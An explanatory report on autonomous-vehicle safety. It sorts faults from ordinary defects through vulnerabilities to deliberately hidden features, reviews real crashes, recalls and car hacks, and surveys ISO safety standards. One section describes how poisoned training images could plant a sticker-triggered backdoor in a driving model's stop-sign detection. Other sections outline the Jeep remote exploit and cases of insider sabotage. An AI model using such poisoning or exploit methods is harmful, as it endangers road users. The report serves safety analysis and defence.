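# Autonomous road vehicles: safety from software failure and from deliberately hidden features

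## What is the difference between a defect, a vulnerability and a hidden feature?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do the whole task of driving a road vehicle, at least under stated conditions. In February 2026, Waymo's fleet of 3,000 robotaxis gave over 400,000 rides a week, according to the company's *Advice, Not Control* (2026). The software in such a vehicle can cause harm because its developers made a mistake or because somebody hid a harmful function in it.

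A *defect* is an unintended fault in requirements, design, code, data or training that can make the vehicle behave unsafely. A *vulnerability* is a defect or weakness that an attacker can use to make the vehicle misbehave. A *hidden feature* is a function that somebody added on purpose and concealed from those who assess, buy or use the vehicle. Its *trigger* is the input, place, time, message or sequence of events that activates it. A *backdoor* is a hidden feature in a trained model that behaves normally until the trigger appears.

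### How the car drives itself

For more than two decades, most developers built driving software as a chain of modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and a localisation layer compares the data with a map to work out where the car is. The perception module finds and classifies objects and estimates their speed. The prediction module forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. The planning module then computes a path for the car, and the control module turns the path into steering, throttle and braking commands. For the car to stop at a stop sign, perception must detect the sign, planning must include a stop in the path and control must apply the brakes. A fault at any of these points can cause the same missed stop.

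The newer approach, which engineers call "end-to-end" driving, replaces the chain with one neural network that turns sensor data directly into steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who favour it, describe two phases of training. The network first learns to copy competent human drivers, then improves on rare and dangerous situations through rewards for safe behaviour, much of it in simulation. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than on rules that programmers write for things like stop signs. Tesla made the change in 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software dropped thousands of lines of hand-written code. In doing so, it lost some of its ability to inspect the software. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the modular approach had been "so much easier to debug", as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving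 systems are more similar than people think* reported.

The two designs overlap more than their labels suggest. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), calls "end-to-end" an overloaded term and points out that such systems still have internal structure. Waymo's design falls between the two. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its model end to end, but the model also outputs a readable list of objects and road elements that other software can check during the drive. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate onboard layer then tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Such a layer is generally called a *runtime monitor*, which is a separate, simpler component that checks the driving software's output and can override it. Waymo's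 layer itself uses AI, so "simpler" may fit it only loosely. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. He has a commercial interest in that view, though a competitor's remark, Elluswamy's about debugging, supports part of it.

### Levels, operating conditions and outside links

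The engineering standards body SAE International defines the usual scale of automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. From Level 3 upwards the automated driving system does the entire driving task while it is engaged, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. A Level 3 system may still need a person to take over. A Level 4 system must handle its own failures and come to a safe stop without help, but it works only in certain areas or conditions. Level 5 has no such restriction. The levels describe features rather than whole vehicles, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out, so one car can offer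 a Level 2 feature in town and a Level 3 feature on the motorway.

*Operating conditions* are the roads, weather, speeds and times for which developers design an automated driving system. Engineers call these the "operational design domain". The definitions have also begun to matter in law. The U.S. Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senators Moreno and Slotkin introduced in April, expressly counts machine-learning models as part of a vehicle's software.

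An *over-the-air update* is new software that the maker sends to the car wirelessly, without a workshop visit. A maker can repair thousands of cars this way within days, but can also spread a new fault just as fast. A *fleet-wide event* occurs when the same failure or attack affects many vehicles at once because they share software.

The other link is remote assistance, in which a person remotely advises a car that cannot proceed or is unsure how to. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports how seven companies said they provide it. Remote staff generally give guidance and do not steer or brake, but Tesla told the senator that its operators can take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, Waymo said that some of its US staff could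 prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, but that this had never happened outside training. The average one-way delay ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and several companies said that a car often pulls over if the link fails. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

A *remote access function* is any channel through which the maker or operator can command or update a vehicle from a distance, whether or not the maker documents it.

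### How engineers sort faults

Much of the vocabulary for computer failure comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). The paper defines a failure as an event in which a system stops delivering correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. For example, a wrong line of code in a car (the fault) could leave a stop sign off the list of detected objects (the error), and the car could then roll through the junction (the failure).

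A fault, whether an honest mistake or sabotage, can lie dormant until some input, the "activation pattern", makes it active. A trigger is an activation pattern that somebody chose. An ordinary bug's pattern is accidental, and in large programs it can depend on such a rare combination of circumstances that engineers struggle to reproduce the bug.

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether a fault arose in development or in use, and whether it affects hardware or software. Combining the eight would give 256 classes, of which they consider 31 likely. Two of the viewpoints are easy to confuse: *objective* separates malicious faults, introduced to cause harm, from all others, while *intent* separates deliberate actions from unintended ones. The taxonomy applies intent only to faults without malice, because malicious faults, such as logic bombs (malicious code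 that waits for a date or event), are always deliberate.

The distinction matters because engineers often take risks on purpose, usually to save money or to make a system faster or easier to use. Suppose a car keeps braking for stop signs printed on advertisements, and an engineer makes the perception module report a sign only when it is more certain. She meant to change the setting but not to make the car overlook a faded sign at a real junction, and she may learn that it does only after a failure. Her decision was deliberate but not malicious, and the result is still a defect.

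None of the eight viewpoints covers concealment. MITRE's *CWE-912*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes hidden functionality as functions that are absent from the documentation and specification and that users cannot reach in any obvious way. The entry covers malicious code, hidden games and hard-coded accounts that make maintenance cheaper. In one of its examples, a device has secret access commands that the designer meant to use only for failure analysis. Attackers copy the code off the device, find the commands and gain control before the start-up security check has finished. The commands are both a hidden feature and a vulnerability, although the designer meant no harm. Avižienis and colleagues note that a vulnerability can also be malicious. A saboteur has good reason to make one look like a mistake, so the code alone may not show whether it was deliberate.

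Two professions, safety engineering and security engineering, have formed around this divide. Matthew Wood, safety engineering lead at the car supplier Aptiv, told Automotive Testing Technology International that safety work deals with "passive adversaries", meaning chance and human accidents, while security work deals with creative people who act on purpose. The main product of safety work is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Security engineers begin with a *threat analysis*, which lists and rates the ways someone could attack the system. They also rely on *provenance*, a verifiable record of where code, data and model weights came from and who changed them.

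The table runs from pure accident to concealed design.

| Kind of fault | Who caused it | Does anyone conceal it? | When it acts | One car or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random hardware failure | Nobody; wear, radiation or a power fault | No | At an unpredictable moment | Usually one |
| Coding defect | A developer, by mistake or poor judgement | No, though it may be hard to find | Whenever its conditions occur | Every car with that software |
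| Performance limit of a sound design | Nobody in particular; the road exceeds what the system can handle | No | When the car meets the difficult situation | Every car of that design, in that situation |
| Exploitable vulnerability | Usually a developer by mistake; an attacker then uses it | The flaw, usually not; the attack, often | When the attacker chooses | One or many, depending on the attacker's reach |
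| Remote access function | The maker or operator, on purpose | Not if documented; sometimes otherwise | When someone with access sends a command or answer | One car or the whole fleet |
| Hidden feature in code | Someone able to change the code, on purpose | Yes | When the trigger occurs | Every car with the code, or only chosen ones |
| Backdoor in a model | Someone able to change the training data, training process or weights, on purpose | Yes | When the trigger reaches the model | Every car with the model that meets the trigger |

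### One missed stop sign, seven causes

In every row of the table, a bystander would see a car approach a stop sign at a quiet junction and not brake.

The cause may be a camera cable that has worked loose. A technician replaces it, and the rest of the fleet can keep driving.

If the cause is a coding defect, the other cars have it too. Waymo reported a similar case in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator. Its cars had long had features to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out, a sign that American school buses extend while children board. The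 fault affected 3,067 vehicles. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and Waymo updated the whole fleet between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The older features had not caused this behaviour before the release, so a review of either those features or the new prediction software alone could easily have missed the problem.

With a performance limit, unlike a defect, the code does what its developers wanted, but low sun or dirt makes a road sign unreadable. The developers can collect more training data, add another kind of sensor or narrow the operating conditions. Some problems are hard to classify as either a performance limit or a defect. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. The cars could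 detect the water, so the problem was at least partly in how they responded. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists both software improvements and new operational protocols as the remedy for problems in freeway construction zones.

An attacker might use a vulnerability to get in through the car's mobile connection and block the braking command. The maker then has to fix the vulnerability in every car that has it, including those nobody has attacked.

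Remote access can also lead a car to pass a stopped school bus without any break-in. On January 12, 2026, two months after Waymo's update, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and asked remote assistance whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes the event but does not yet give a probable cause. To a bystander, it looked like the events of the previous autumn, but the update dealt with a car's own calculation that it was in the way, and here a person gave the wrong answer. Better training for agents might help, as might a rule that no remote answer can overrule a visible stop arm. The companies had assured Senator Edward J.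 Markey's office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but his staff now doubt this. An intruder with an agent's password could deliberately give the same wrong answer.

Suppose a programmer has added a few lines of code that remove stop signs from the list of detected objects after a certain date, in one district of one city. Deleting the lines stops this behaviour, but the maker must still find out who wrote them and what else that person changed, and it cannot safely leave the repair to the same person or supplier.

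A backdoor has no such lines to delete. An attacker might secretly add pictures to the training data that show a stop sign with a small yellow sticker but are labelled as speed-limit signs. A car using the trained model could then stop at ordinary stop signs but drive past those with the sticker. Experimenters measure such a backdoor by its *attack success rate*, the share of trials with the trigger (here, the sticker) present in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Removing a sticker protects only one junction, so to repair the cars, the developers must remove the behaviour from the model's weights or train a new model on data whose provenance they can check.

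## How much harm has each kind caused, and how much could it cause?

Ordinary failures of automated driving have killed and badly injured people, and investigators have explained some of those crashes almost second by second. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a deliberately hidden feature causing a crash that injured anyone.

### The Uber and Cruise crashes

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier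 movements, so it could not predict that she would keep walking into the car's path. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

The software detected the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second pause before any emergency response so that the car would not brake hard at false alarms. They had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while their system drove, and relied on the operator behind the wheel to step in. She was streaming a television programme on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak operator supervision among the contributing factors.

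*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) attributes the death to a failure to identify the pedestrian correctly. That is true but leaves out the pause, the disabled brakes and the distracted operator. Engineers chose the pause deliberately but meant no harm, so it counts as a defect.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but ran her over. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing serious injuries. Cruise's lawyers commissioned a technical review from the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the software had wrongly registered the impact as a collision with the car's side. Moving out of traffic is usually sensible after a minor side collision, but with a pedestrian under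 it, the car should have stayed where it was.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change that response. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and in 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report that left out the dragging. The car's behaviour was also a defect, since nobody had hidden it in the software before the crash.

### Recalls, investigations and outages

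Most robotaxi recalls in 2025 and 2026 concerned narrower problems, such as the school-bus, flooding and construction-zone faults that Waymo reported. In May 2025, Waymo recalled software in 1,212 cars because some had driven into chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA counted 16 such collisions, none of which caused injuries. In the same month, Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled 270 vehicles after one wrongly predicted another car's path and crashed in Las Vegas.

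Tesla's driver-assistance software runs in far more vehicles. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. The agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system in these cars, which means a driver must supervise it, so it can be hard to work out how much of a crash was the software's fault and how much was the driver's.

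The first account of a crash can mislead, as a fatal one in Katy, Texas, shows. A Tesla Model 3 left a residential road and hit a house, killing Martha Ávila, who was 76. The driver said that the automation had been in control while he briefly lost consciousness. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports the NTSB's preliminary finding that Full Self-Driving was engaged but the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the software. The car reached 73 miles per hour in a 30 mph zone. Police arrested the driver on a manslaughter charge, and Ávila's estate has sued him and Tesla. A count of "crashes with Full Self-Driving engaged" would include this one, although the software did not command the acceleration. The federal investigations are still open.

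The closest American robotaxis have come to a fleet-wide event was on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Nobody is known to have been hurt. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and said they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood still in junctions until Waymo suspended the service. One feature of the shared design had affected cars all over the city, without an attacker or new software. A stationary car can block an ambulance, but it's much less dangerous than a car that accelerates into a junction.

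### Crash rates against human drivers

Researchers compare crashes per million miles to judge whether automated cars are safer than human drivers, because individual crashes cannot show this. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (2024), by Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, makes this comparison. Waymo's cars, with no human driver, had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 2.8 for human drivers in the same cities. The researchers raised the human figure to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police.

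Their follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles of driving up to January 2025. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than the human benchmark. The fleet has since passed 200 million miles, so this comparison covers less than a third of its driving.

The average human driver may be too low a standard, because that average includes old cars without automatic braking. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), by Di Lillo and colleagues from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, partly addresses this problem by also comparing Waymo's cars with recent models that have modern safety equipment. Over 25.3 million miles, third parties made two injury claims against Waymo's cars, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Waymo's rate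 of injury claims was also 90% lower than that of the recent models. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on police reports, but Waymo again took part in the study.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that robotaxis have not driven far enough for anyone to claim that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. American drivers are involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so even at that rate one would expect fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is strong, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker, and neither result automatically applies to another company's cars. A good crash record also cannot rule out a hidden feature, because a feature that has not yet been triggered will not have caused any crashes.

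### Deliberate harm

Volkswagen's defeat device, which reduced a car's emissions only during official tests, was a hidden feature that harmed people by polluting the air rather than by causing crashes. There is also evidence of malicious code in cars on the road. In June 2026, the security company Kaspersky discovered malware made for DoFun's Android-based head units, the computers behind a car's central screen. According to The Hacker News' *Automotive Security*, it spread through the units' built-in updaters and was meant to commit advertising fraud and create a network of hijacked devices. The attackers wanted money and had no financial reason to cause a crash.

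Security researchers have shown that outsiders can do worse. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015), Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek described how they took over a Jeep Cherokee. The Jeep's entertainment unit had a mobile connection and accepted commands over it without a password. The unit's main processor could not send messages to the brakes, but a second chip in the unit could. That chip accepted new software without checking where it came from, so the researchers installed their own version and used it to send false messages to the rest of the car.

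Security researchers cut the power to a Jeep's wheels from miles away while a journalist was driving it on a motorway in St Louis. In a car park, they disabled its brakes. New Atlas' *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* reports that they could also interfere with the steering, but only at low speed in reverse. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles for a software update (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). The Jeep had a vulnerability, not a hidden feature, but the case showed that one flaw could expose a very large number of cars to the same remote attack.

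Later work suggests that this kind of route is still open. During a 2025 audit, Kaspersky found a previously unknown flaw in a contractor's publicly accessible application and used it to take control of a carmaker's telematics system, which exchanges data with its vehicles. An attacker could have forced gear changes or switched off engines while people were driving, according to MENA TECH's *Serious security flaws found threatening vehicle safety, Kaspersky shares its findings*. Other hacks are more limited, such as one in which researchers at PCA Cyber Security got into a Volkswagen ID.4 through Bluetooth, tracked it, recorded a conversation inside and operated its wipers, heating and sunroof. They had to be within Bluetooth range, and someone in the car had to accept the pairing. Volkswagen said safety was never at risk, but its updates came 18 months after the discovery, according to Cybernews'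 *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat*.

Insiders would not need to break in. The documented cases at vehicle companies include an attempted bribe, an actual logic bomb and misuse of a remote access function:

- In 2010, more than 100 customers of Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, found that their cars would not start or that the horns would not stop. The dealership had fitted devices that let it immobilise a car when the buyer fell behind on payments. Police arrested a former employee, who they said had used a colleague's password. The devices could not stop a car that was already running.
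- In 2018, Elon Musk told Tesla's staff that an employee had changed the code of the company's manufacturing system under false usernames. The employee denied sabotage and described himself as a whistleblower.
- In 2020, a Russian man offered a Tesla employee in Nevada $1 million to install malware on the company's network, as part of a plan to steal data and demand a ransom. The employee told Tesla, and the man later pleaded guilty.
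- In 2025, a US court sentenced Davis Lu, a former software developer at Eaton, to four years in prison. Eaton makes power equipment and vehicle parts. Lu had written code that would lock out the company's users if anyone disabled his own account, and in 2019 it did so to thousands of them.

Lu's code is the closest match to a hidden feature with a trigger. It worked as he intended at a company that supplies the vehicle industry, but it ran on the office network, not in a vehicle. These cases show that some insiders are willing and able to sabotage their employers. None involved driving software, which may mean that sabotage of driving software is rare, or that nobody has recognised it.

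### What the counts of vulnerabilities measure

Researchers can at least count the known weaknesses that an attacker might use. Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 vehicle software vulnerabilities recorded in the US National Vulnerability Database from January 2022 to September 2024. They published the results in *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026. Öz reports that external applications (websites, phone apps and cloud services) accounted for 36.2% of the flaws. Chips and embedded software accounted for 23.5%, and telematics for 14.8%. More flaws arose during coding than at any other stage, followed by design.

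The University of Gothenburg's announcement, *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car*, describes a shift in security flaws from the car's computers to the services around it. The share of flaws in external services had nearly tripled since an earlier study covering 2010 to 2019, according to Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*.

That shift partly reflects what people reported. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (Basu and Staron, 2025), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, counts 1,663 vulnerabilities between 2018 and September 2024 and gives yearly numbers. Flaws in external applications rose from 9 in 2018 to 53 in 2023. Over the same years, flaws in chips and embedded software fell from 134 to 22, after a peak of 334 in 2019 that came largely from reports about Qualcomm's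 chips. The share of flaws in external services would therefore have risen even if their count had stayed flat.

Severity is just as hard to interpret. In the 413-flaw study, about 45% of the vulnerabilities were rated high severity and another 16% critical, compared with 5% critical in earlier research, New Atlas reports. But in Basu and Staron's longer series, the average severity score fell from 8.08 out of 10 in 2019 to 7.19 in 2024. The two results cover different periods and sets of flaws, so they do not establish that vehicle software is becoming more dangerous.

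The counts also depend on how hard people look for flaws. Researchers at Télécom SudParis scanned operating systems that carmakers use and found 1,203 known flaws in Automotive Grade Linux, 56 in the safety-certified QNX Neutrino and 8 in the much smaller Eclipse S-CORE. Popular open systems contain more software, but they attract more researchers too, as Help Net Security's *The automotive software vulnerabilities hiding in your dashboard* (2026) points out. In the laboratory, the team tried one attack on three platforms that nominally had the same weakness. The attack knocked out a service on Red Hat's and Tesla's software but failed on Android Automotive.

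Only 17 of the automotive flaws from the period that Basu's team studied appear in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Basu told Öz that not every flaw can be attacked remotely or gives access to driving controls, and that the study cannot show what share of cars someone could hack. The study also provides little evidence about hidden features, because the database lists weaknesses that somebody found and reported, which leaves out any feature that is still concealed.

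The same team scanned 20 open-source projects that carmakers use in vehicles or to develop software, and found 827 vulnerable libraries, which are ready-made components that many programs can share. Some libraries appeared in several projects, so a single vulnerable one could end up in several makers' cars at once. However, the 20 projects may not represent the industry.

### An illustrative comparison of expected deaths

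The past record is a reason to focus on ordinary failures, but it comes from small fleets. The following calculation is only an illustration for a larger fleet, and its inputs are assumed round numbers, not measurements.

If 100,000 automated cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 5 billion miles in total. At 1 death per 100 million miles, a little below the American average, ordinary crashes would kill 50 people a year.

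Now suppose that an attack or a faulty update strikes the whole fleet while 30,000 of the cars are moving. If 1% of those cars crash, there are 300 crashes, and if 1 crash in 10 kills one person, 30 people die. If all 30,000 crash, 3,000 people die. Multiplying the deaths by the chance of such an event in any one year gives the expected deaths per year:

| Assumed chance of a fleet-wide event in a year | Expected deaths a year if 1% of moving cars crash | Expected deaths a year if all moving cars crash | Deaths a year from ordinary crashes |
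|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 3 | 50 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 30 | 50 |
| 10% | 3 | 300 | 50 |

If the worst event, in which every moving car crashes, has a 1% chance of happening each year, it would kill fewer people per year on average than ordinary crashes do. At 10%, it would kill six times as many as ordinary crashes. An event that kills 3,000 people would match ordinary crashes if its chance were 1 in 60 each year, and one that kills 30 would have to happen more than once a year.

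The ranking therefore depends on how likely a fleet-wide event is and how many people it would kill, and nobody has measured either. No deadly fleet-wide event has happened so far, but that is little evidence that one is unlikely, because fleets of fully automated cars, such as Waymo's 3,000, have been small. The assumption that 1 crash in 10 is fatal is probably too high for city traffic. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the crashes that American police record kill anyone, and at 1 in 100 the worst case falls from 3,000 deaths to 300. An attacker, though, could wait until many of the cars were on fast roads, where crashes are more likely to be fatal.

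As developers fix defects, a fleet-wide event becomes a larger share of the remaining risk, unless the same work also makes such an event less likely or less deadly. If they cut ordinary deaths to 5 a year, even a 1 in 600 chance of the worst event would matter as much as those deaths.

People who have taken a position tend to start from either ordinary failures or rare catastrophes. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for nearly perfect automated cars would lead to many more deaths, because human drivers would go on killing people in the meantime. They start from average crash rates, which leads them to put ordinary failures first. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog put the rare catastrophe first in *Kill Switch* (2019). It warned that an attack on a fleet of connected cars at rush hour could kill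 about 3,000 people, and it called for a physical switch to cut a car off from the internet. That figure describes a hypothetical scenario and doesn't show how likely such an attack is.

Dray Agha, of the security company Huntress, takes a middle position, telling Cybernews that carmakers should treat cybersecurity as urgently as mechanical safety. Basu recommends that carmakers separate driving systems from entertainment and outside connections, so that a break-in at one point does not automatically reach the brakes. This separation would lower the number of deaths in the calculation whatever the chance of an attack, but it would not stop a hidden feature inside the driving software itself.

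## How do developers show that a driving system is safe from ordinary failures?

Developers need evidence that a car is safe before it has a crash record. They first study what happens when a part fails, then what can go wrong even when every part works. They test the software in simulation, on closed tracks and in traffic, and assemble the results into a safety case.

Car engineers define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes the main industry standard, which defines unreasonable risk as risk that is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition leaves open who decides what is unacceptable and where the limit lies.

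### When a part fails

The standard is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, now in its second edition (2018). It covers *functional safety*, meaning protection from harm caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) describes the concept phase, in which engineers define the system and then carry out a hazard analysis. They ask how each function could go wrong (for example, braking too much, too little, not at all, or at the wrong time) and combine each malfunction with the situations in which it could happen.

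Developers then rate each combination on three scales. A demonstration page from the documentation tool Sphinx-Needs lists the classes in each scale. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal or possibly fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often a car is in the situation, not how often the part fails. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means the people involved could hardly prevent the harm.

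Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard lists the combinations in a table, but adding the ratings gives the same answer when each is at least 1. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, the ordinary quality process is enough.

Suppose a car brakes as hard as it can at 70 miles per hour on a motorway with nothing in front of it. A lorry behind could hit it at high speed, so the severity is S3. Ordinary cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time on such roads, so the exposure is E4. The harm depends mainly on how the driver behind reacts. If fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the crash, the controllability is C3 and the hazard reaches level D.

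| Version of the hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking on a motorway; many following drivers cannot avoid a crash | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| The same, but more than 90% of following drivers can avoid it | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| The system cuts the braking short, so any crash is less severe | S2 | E4 | C2 | B |
| Full braking in a slow queue | S1 | E4 | C1 | None |

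Engineers then write a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake hard on a motorway without a reason", and derive detailed requirements from it. At level D, the target for random hardware failures that would violate the goal is less than one per 100 million hours of operation. Software does not wear out, so the standard prescribes development methods for it instead of a target failure rate. At level D, for example, it strongly recommends tests that show each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

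A developer can also divide a requirement between two independent parts. The car might brake fully only if both the radar and the camera report an obstacle, and each could then meet a lower level than D. But such a car may fail to brake for a pedestrian whom only one of them detects. Uber's engineers made a similar trade-off when they added the one-second pause to prevent false alarms. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* criticises the standard because companies in practice judge hazards one at a time, and it does not explicitly require them to examine how unrelated hazards interact or to add up the risk of the whole car. The standard also implicitly assumes that a car will be safe if it does what its designers intended.

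The ratings depend on judgement. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), about cars with motors inside their wheels, describes how hard it is to quantify controllability. *Risk Management Core* (2023) says that risk estimates are not entirely objective, because the engineers making them differ in experience and knowledge of the system. In the motorway example, changing controllability by one class lowers the level from D to C, and few companies have measured how many drivers would avoid that crash.

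### When there is no driver to step in

The standard was developed with human-driven cars in mind, and controllability usually refers to the driver's reaction. The consultancy Kugler Maag notes that it can also refer to someone else's reaction, such as a pedestrian jumping out of the way. Other road users can still react to a robotaxi, but nobody inside it can take over.

Removing the driver can raise the safety integrity level assigned to a familiar fault. For example, a steering fault might make a car drift towards the next lane on a motorway, slowly enough for at least 99% of drivers to correct it. The ratings are S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C1 for controllability, which give level B. Without a driver, controllability becomes C3 and the level rises to D. Remote staff cannot replace the driver, because most of them do not steer and their connection adds a delay.

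A driver-assistance system can often respond to a fault by sounding a warning and switching itself off, but a driverless car has to keep steering and braking until it has stopped somewhere safe. It therefore needs backup parts that still work after the first failure.

One could argue that the automated system is itself a driver, so its ability to escape danger should count in controllability ratings. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, a description of Waymo's method, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) point out that the ratings did not count this ability and that the industry was still discussing the issue. Counting it seems fair if a separate backup system performs the escape, but would be circular if the escape relied on the same software that had caused the danger.

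### When every part works

Low sun can hide a stop sign from a camera that has no fault. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards under the name *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). Developers using the standard look for weaknesses in the design, the conditions that expose them, and foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while using a Level 2 system. Engineers call low sun a "triggering condition", which is different from the trigger of a hidden feature.

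The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Known hazards are easier to address. Once Waymo's engineers knew that their cars might not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road, they could simulate different water depths, speeds and lighting, change the car's response and test it again. They could also keep the cars off such roads in heavy rain. Developers cannot deliberately test for a hazard that nobody has thought of and no car has met.

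Developers look for unknown hazards by driving in varied places, studying human crashes and near misses, and simulating unusual combinations of conditions. Each hazard they find becomes a known one that engineers can address. The number of unknown hazards should therefore fall, but nobody can count how many remain.

A statistical method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough estimate of how often new types of near miss will occur. The chance that the next observation is of a new type is about the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose engineers sort 100,000 near misses into types, and 50 of the types have appeared only once. About 1 in 2,000 future near misses should then be of a new type. If the fleet has 1,000 near misses a week, that is about one new type every two weeks.

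The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort events into types, and it does not indicate how dangerous the next new type will be. It also holds only while the cars drive in similar places, because moving from Phoenix to a city with snow adds scenarios that were not in the original count.

### Standards for trained models and automated driving

These methods are poorly suited to trained models. A programmer can point to the lines of code that carry out a requirement, but nobody can identify which of the millions of weights in a pedestrian detector do so. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, either. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 and uses newer documents to fill the gap.

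| Document | Current edition | What it covers | A limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | Assumes that a correctly built design is safe |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Harm without a malfunction | Sets no universal number of miles or scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | AI in safety-related vehicle systems | Does not go into the details of particular AI methods |
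| ISO/TS 5083 | First, April 2025 | Design, testing and monitoring of Level 3 and 4 systems | Exempts systems already in use or development |
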